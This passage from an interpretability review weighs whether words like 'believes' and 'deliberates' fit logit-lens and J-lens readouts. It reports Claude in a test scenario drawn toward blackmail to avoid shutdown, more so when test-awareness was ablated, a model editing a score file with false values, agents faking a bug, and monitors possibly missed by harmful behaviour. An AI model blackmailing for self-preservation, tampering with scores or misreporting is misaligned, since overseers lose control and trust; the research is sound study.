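The best evidence for rival candidates comes from the models that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained from scratch on a simplified version of ProsQA with only 40 tokens. In a two-layer model, the latent thoughts decoded mainly to the correct next category, but other possible next categories also received substantial probability. Without its latent thoughts, this model's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8%.

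Width also mattered more than depth. Among models with about 15 million parameters, a two-layer model with hidden states of 768 numbers reached 96.0%, while a 12-layer model with hidden states of 320 numbers reached 72.4%. We would expect this if a latent thought had to store several categories at once.

However, the drop to 13.8% overstates how much of the search happens in the latent thoughts. Training taught these models to name the first category in the chain after one thought, the second after two, and so on. A model with no latent thoughts may therefore name the wrong point in the chain instead of answering the question. That would explain why its accuracy was far below the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

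The spread of probability could also be ordinary uncertainty about the next category. To show that the model is searching, researchers could remove one wrong category from a latent thought and check whether the categories that follow from it disappear from the next thought. Removing the correct category should then make the model fail. They would also need to change the puzzle so that a different path leads to one of the two options, and check that the model's choice follows the new path. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues removed only whole sets of latent thoughts.

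None of these experiments shows a model that keeps rival candidates and chooses between them based on the evidence for each. The evidence that models work through steps in sequence is much stronger, especially for the small looped models and for CODI on short problems. But most of these models are very small. Llama-3.1-70B, an ordinary open model from 2024, has 20 times as many parameters as Huginn and more than 500 times as many as the GPT-2 model used in Coconut. The soft-thinking tests used models with 32 billion parameters, but nobody had trained those models to use a blended input.

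## Whether "considers", "believes" and "deliberates" are the right words

Wu and colleagues wrote that a model given a blend of two tokens initially considers both paths. Their measurements gave a ranked list of words at each layer, and "considers" adds a claim about what the model did with those words.

### How researchers describe readouts

Such wording is common, even among researchers who know its limits. In the graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe a series of logit-lens readouts as the "evolution of belief". Yet they argue in their chapter on machine cognition that the best evidence for a mental capacity comes from interventions. Barez and colleagues write that the logit lens gives insight into a model's "decision-making process" and shows when the model "commits" to an output, but then call the method correlational.

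Some researchers use plainer terms. *What do your logits know?* (2026), a study of how much information different parts of a model carry, calls the scores from middle layers "pseudo-logits". Lincroft and colleagues write that the lens shows what information is present in a state, not what the model will output or which information it uses.

The table gives a neutral wording for each of four phrases. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies why telling a model not to use a word can backfire.

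| Phrase | Measurement | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| "Current belief of the model" (van Duijn and colleagues) | Logit-lens probabilities at one layer | The unembedding turns this state into these probabilities |
| The model's "preference at that depth" (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal) | The order of four answer letters | The lens scores one letter above the other three |
| The model has not yet "decided" (*Semantic Gravity Wells*) | A probability near zero for the target word in the first 22 of 28 layers | The logit lens does not find the word in these layers |
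| "Strategic deliberations" (Gurnee and colleagues) | Words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" in J-lens readouts | The hidden states carry concepts related to blackmail before the model replies |

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down that day. Gurnee and colleagues found "leverage" in the readouts at the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" at the shutdown notice. Just before the reply, the readout contained "leverage", "threatening" and "solution". They describe this as the model's "consideration of coercion as a response". But anyone who followed the plot would think of blackmail, even with no plan to commit it. The words show that the model recognised the opportunity, but not whether it weighed blackmail against another course of action.

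Gurnee and colleagues did intervene in this scenario, but on different words. They ablated the directions for "fake", "fictional", "scenario" and other signs that the model took the situation for a test. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs, so this information probably helped restrain the model. But the model also wrote out its reasoning before acting, and it stated that the scenario was a test in 71% of runs without the ablation and only 3% with it. The edit may therefore have worked by keeping those words out of the written reasoning, in which case the result is weak evidence about silent deliberation.

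Anthropic's public summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), uses stronger language than the paper. In one audit, Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file that held the score. "Manipulation" appeared in the readout as the model typed the false values. According to Anthropic, the lens "reveals its intentions". But "manipulation" also accurately describes what the model was already doing, and a label for the act would look the same in a readout as an intention behind it. To tell the two apart, researchers could ablate the word before the model turns to the file and see whether it still makes the edit.

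### A belief defined by a measurement

A mental word is less of a problem when researchers define it and test it. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) describes a training method that has to choose where to branch off from a written solution and try another continuation. In one version, the program stops at each line break, appends a phrase like "So the final answer is", and uses the logit lens to measure how probable the solution's eventual answer is at every layer. The "belief shift" is the distance between the results at two successive line breaks. If the log probabilities at three layers go from (−6, −5, −3) to (−6, −3, −1), the shift is

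√(0² + 2² + 2²) = 2.8

The researchers checked this by having the model finish the solution many times from each line break and recording how often it got the right answer. A good place to branch is one where this rate changes sharply. They tried three measures of belief shift, and one of the three ranked first in each of eight combinations of model and benchmark, ahead of alternatives such as uncertainty about the next token.

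"Belief" is defensible here as the name of a quantity that predicts something. "Changes its mind" is a stronger description because it implies that one answer replaced another. The logit-lens version follows a single answer, so it can't show whether another answer became less likely, or which one. Another version compares the model's whole distribution over the first token of the answer, and could show one answer replacing another. Both versions prompt the model for an answer at a point where it might not otherwise have been preparing one.

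### The claim of a global workspace

The most disputed mental term of 2026, "global workspace", is in the title of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It comes from a theory of consciousness in the brain that the psychologist Bernard Baars originated. The theory holds that many specialised processes run in parallel, mostly unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace with limited capacity, which broadcasts it to the other processes. The person can then report it, reason with it and act on it. In the version that Dehaene, Naccache and Changeux developed, information enters the workspace through "ignition", in which brain activity suddenly amplifies itself and spreads about a quarter of a second after a stimulus. Otherwise, the activity dies away.

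Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens, which is designed to find representations that Claude can put into words. They found that Claude could bring these representations to mind on request, reason with them and reuse them for different questions, but did not need them for many routine tasks. The J-space is their name for the part of the hidden state built from a few J-lens directions.

The structure of the network also fits the theory in some respects. The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the hidden states. In the middle layers, the MLPs amplify J-lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. Some attention heads are especially good at copying these directions from one position to another. When Gurnee and colleagues switched off the top 1% of such heads, Claude's success rate at naming a concept they had planted in its hidden states fell from 54% to 9%.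 Switching off random heads had no such effect.

They limit their claim to access consciousness, meaning that information is available for reasoning, report and the control of action. They take no position on whether subjective experience comes with it. They also list what the language model lacks compared with the brain, including clearly separate processors and the recurrent loops through which the brain is thought to broadcast information.

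### What the invited commentators accept

Dehaene and Naccache welcome the result and go beyond it by interpreting unspoken words such as "fake" and "fraud", along with signs of deceptive intent, as clear indicators of a "covert deliberation space". But they write that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated", and proposed presenting inputs of graded strength to look for a threshold. Gurnee and colleagues responded with the blended country names, where the middle layers settled on one country. Dehaene and Naccache regard this as a sign of limited capacity, though they aren't sure the limits resemble those in humans.

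They see other differences too. The brain probably has dedicated workspace neurons, while the J-space shares its units with everything else the model represents. Brain activity continues without input, but a transformer only reacts to its text. Claude also has no body and no lasting memory of episodes.

Ignition would make the J-space a poor place to look for deliberation between candidates. If candidates compete to enter the workspace and only the winner gets in, a readout would show only the winner. The losing candidates would be in earlier layers, where J-lens readouts are mostly unintelligible. The model could still deliberate by bringing options into the workspace one at a time, over several layers or tokens, but researchers would have to show that it compares them.

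Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, separate three claims of increasing strength:

| Claim | What it requires | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged set | Some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning | Strong support |
| Privileged stream | These representations also form a unified whole, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and what it affects | Some signs, not yet convincing |
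| Workspace as in the theory | The stream also connects specialised modules and broadcasts to all of them | Modules and full broadcast not shown |

A set of representations that doesn't form a stream might include some that serve arithmetic and others that serve creative writing, with little influence on each other. The attention-head results don't rule this out, because the reported scores are averages and each head might copy only part of the J-space. Butlin and colleagues say that models might deliberate by using the J-space to assess different options in terms of their goals. This is close to this report's definition of deliberation, but they don't claim that anyone has observed models doing it.

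Nanda prefers a narrower description, working memory. A model that works through several steps before writing a token has to store the intermediate results somewhere. If many parts of the network read and write the same concept, sharing one direction for it is efficient. Nanda is convinced that Claude has such a working memory and that the J-lens gives approximate access to it, but offers no strong opinion on the comparison with a global workspace. This description covers "spider" and the successive results of a sum without implying that the model considered alternatives.

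### Does the method build in its result?

In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel rejects the workspace claim. To test a theory of consciousness, researchers compare what the theory predicts a subject is conscious of with what they infer from the subject's behaviour, usually from reports. If the theory equates consciousness with whatever can be reported, prediction and inference will always match, and no experiment could refute the theory. According to Hoel, the J-lens creates this problem because it measures an average effect on later words, which is itself a measure of reportability.

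Hoel also offers a simpler reading of the other evidence. "Ignition" might only mean that the model settles on one interpretation of an ambiguous input, and "broadcast" might only mean that later layers are more likely to use information the model can report. One of the few findings the method doesn't guarantee is that the J-lens directions fall into early, middle and late blocks of layers. But someone else analyzed open models and didn't find the sharp blocks, a result Hoel treats as preliminary. Gurnee and colleagues had already conceded that the transition is more gradual in some models, and that their judgment of where the workspace ends was "somewhat post-hoc".

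Butlin and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They agree that directions might be unusually influential just because researchers selected them for their effect on the output. But they argue that the central finding is far from trivial, because nobody could have predicted that the directions would have all of these effects.

Hoel asks how reportability could fail to involve internal reasoning. It could if the J-lens found only the copy of "spider" that the model uses to name the animal, and not the one it uses to look up the number of legs. The Texas swap at the last token in Gemma-3-4B had this kind of result, changing which state the model could name but not the capital it gave, so the spider swap in Claude was a test that could have failed.

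The experiment with blended countries partly answers the worry about the layers. Its first measurement, made without the J-lens, found the sharp switch at about the depth where J-lens readouts become meaningful. So the lens alone doesn't explain the change at that depth, although a network without a workspace could also have such a switch.

Hoel's objection is convincing against using J-lens readouts to measure consciousness. It is much weaker against the claim that the decoded words take part in the computation, because that claim is based on the interventions.

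### What counts as a representation or a belief

Philosophers have proposed standards that don't depend on a theory of consciousness. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) argues that a component represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information for its task, and the component can get the property wrong. "Spider" in Claude meets all three requirements. The swap shows that the component can be wrong, since the state then indicates an ant while the text describes a spider, and Claude gives the answer that would be right for an ant. When Claude continues a Spanish passage, "Spanish" at the edited tokens meets only the first requirement. Whether a decoded word counts as a representation can therefore depend on the task.

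Belief requires more, and Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions for it in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. The model's internal marking of statements as true should be accurate, coherent (a statement and its negation shouldn't both count as true), uniform across subjects, and used by the model. A logit-lens readout isn't designed to meet these conditions, because it ranks possible next words. After "The flat-earther insisted that the Earth is", a good model should predict "flat", whatever it has learned about the Earth.

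In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. These beliefs need not correspond to anything readable inside the system. In an earlier example of Dennett's, someone says that a chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This describes the program's play usefully and accurately, although no line of its code contains that rule. By this standard, we could say that a model believes Austin is the capital of Texas if this predicted its answers to many different questions. That would be a claim about the whole model, and decoding "Austin" at layer 20 would be neither necessary nor sufficient to establish it.

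Shanahan (2022) is more cautious in *Talking About Large Language Models*. A model asked which country lies south of Rwanda may answer "Burundi", but it has computed which words are likely to come next, and on its own it can't check them against the world. Shanahan accepts "knows" and "believes" as everyday shorthand but warns against taking them literally. This is a good reason for caution about saying that a model believes something, but it isn't evidence against intermediate steps, because a network may have to compute "spider" in order to predict "8".

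In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati and colleagues (2025) object to mental language for the text that models write before answering. They point to models that reach correct solutions after invalid steps, and to models that perform well after training on steps from other problems. Text can thus look like reasoning without playing the role in producing the answer that its wording suggests. The same caution applies to decoded words, which are readable because the lens converts every state into vocabulary. But the argument concerns written tokens, and the experiments that replaced "spider" or "21" and got the predicted new answer provide the kind of evidence needed to address it.

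### The risks of using mental words and of refusing them

Describing a readout with words like "believes" can make it seem more complete than it is. If a safety team treats J-lens words as a model's intentions, it may conclude that a model has no bad intentions because no alarming words appear. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space, and they don't consider monitoring the J-space sufficient.

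Mental words can also lead researchers to stop investigating too early. "Claude knows the passage is in Spanish, so it continues in Spanish" fits the readout perfectly, and a researcher satisfied with that explanation would have had no reason to try the swap. In the blackmail scenario, "consideration of coercion" fits the readout equally well, and the corresponding test would be to ablate "leverage" and "threatening".

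Avoiding all such words also has a drawback, because comparisons with human thought have suggested experiments. People seem to need conscious access to learn a link between two stimuli separated by a second or two, but not between stimuli that overlap. After Dehaene and Naccache raised this, the Anthropic team tried sequences in which the first word determines the last, so that a sequence starting with "violin" always ends with "river". In preliminary results, ablating the J-space impaired the prediction when many words came between the two, but not when they were adjacent.

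The workspace idea also led Gurnee and colleagues to a new training method. If a model reasons with representations of what it might say, training it to say something different when interrupted should also change how it acts when nobody interrupts. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to give ethical reflections when asked to pause in the middle of a task. They then tested it on 27 transcripts in which an agent had faked a software bug, asking only for a progress summary. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Ablating words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25. Thinking in terms of "pseudo-logits" would probably not have led anyone to this training, but other theories could have, so the result is only modest support for a workspace.

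### Which words the four tests allow

A reasonable policy is to use mental words freely when forming hypotheses and to let the evidence decide which ones appear in the findings:

| Evidence | Wording it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A readout alone | "Decodes to", "the lens ranks first" | The order of the letters in Qwen's early layers |
| The word also survives another lens and beats a matched baseline | "Carries information about" | "Texas" at the last token in Gemma |
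| An edit also changes the output as predicted | "Uses", "computes as a step" | "Spider" in Claude |
| Rivals also coexist, each with its own effect on the choice | "Considers" | None yet |
| The choice also depends on what speaks for each | "Deliberates", "weighs" | None yet |

"Considers" is a weaker claim than "deliberates" because one can consider two options and then pick one out of habit. But a single decoded word is not enough to support it, since considering something in this sense means treating it as one option among others.

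Some other common words need evidence that the four tests don't provide. "Plans" is justified when changing a later word changes the words that lead up to it, as when "coming fight" became "morning light". "Commits" requires showing that the remaining information in the hidden state can no longer change the answer. "Changes its mind" requires showing that later layers respond to the earlier answer, not just that a second mechanism outweighs it. "Believes" requires consistent behaviour across many questions or a representation of truth that meets Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. A model could pass all four tests for a choice between two rhymes without believing anything about either.
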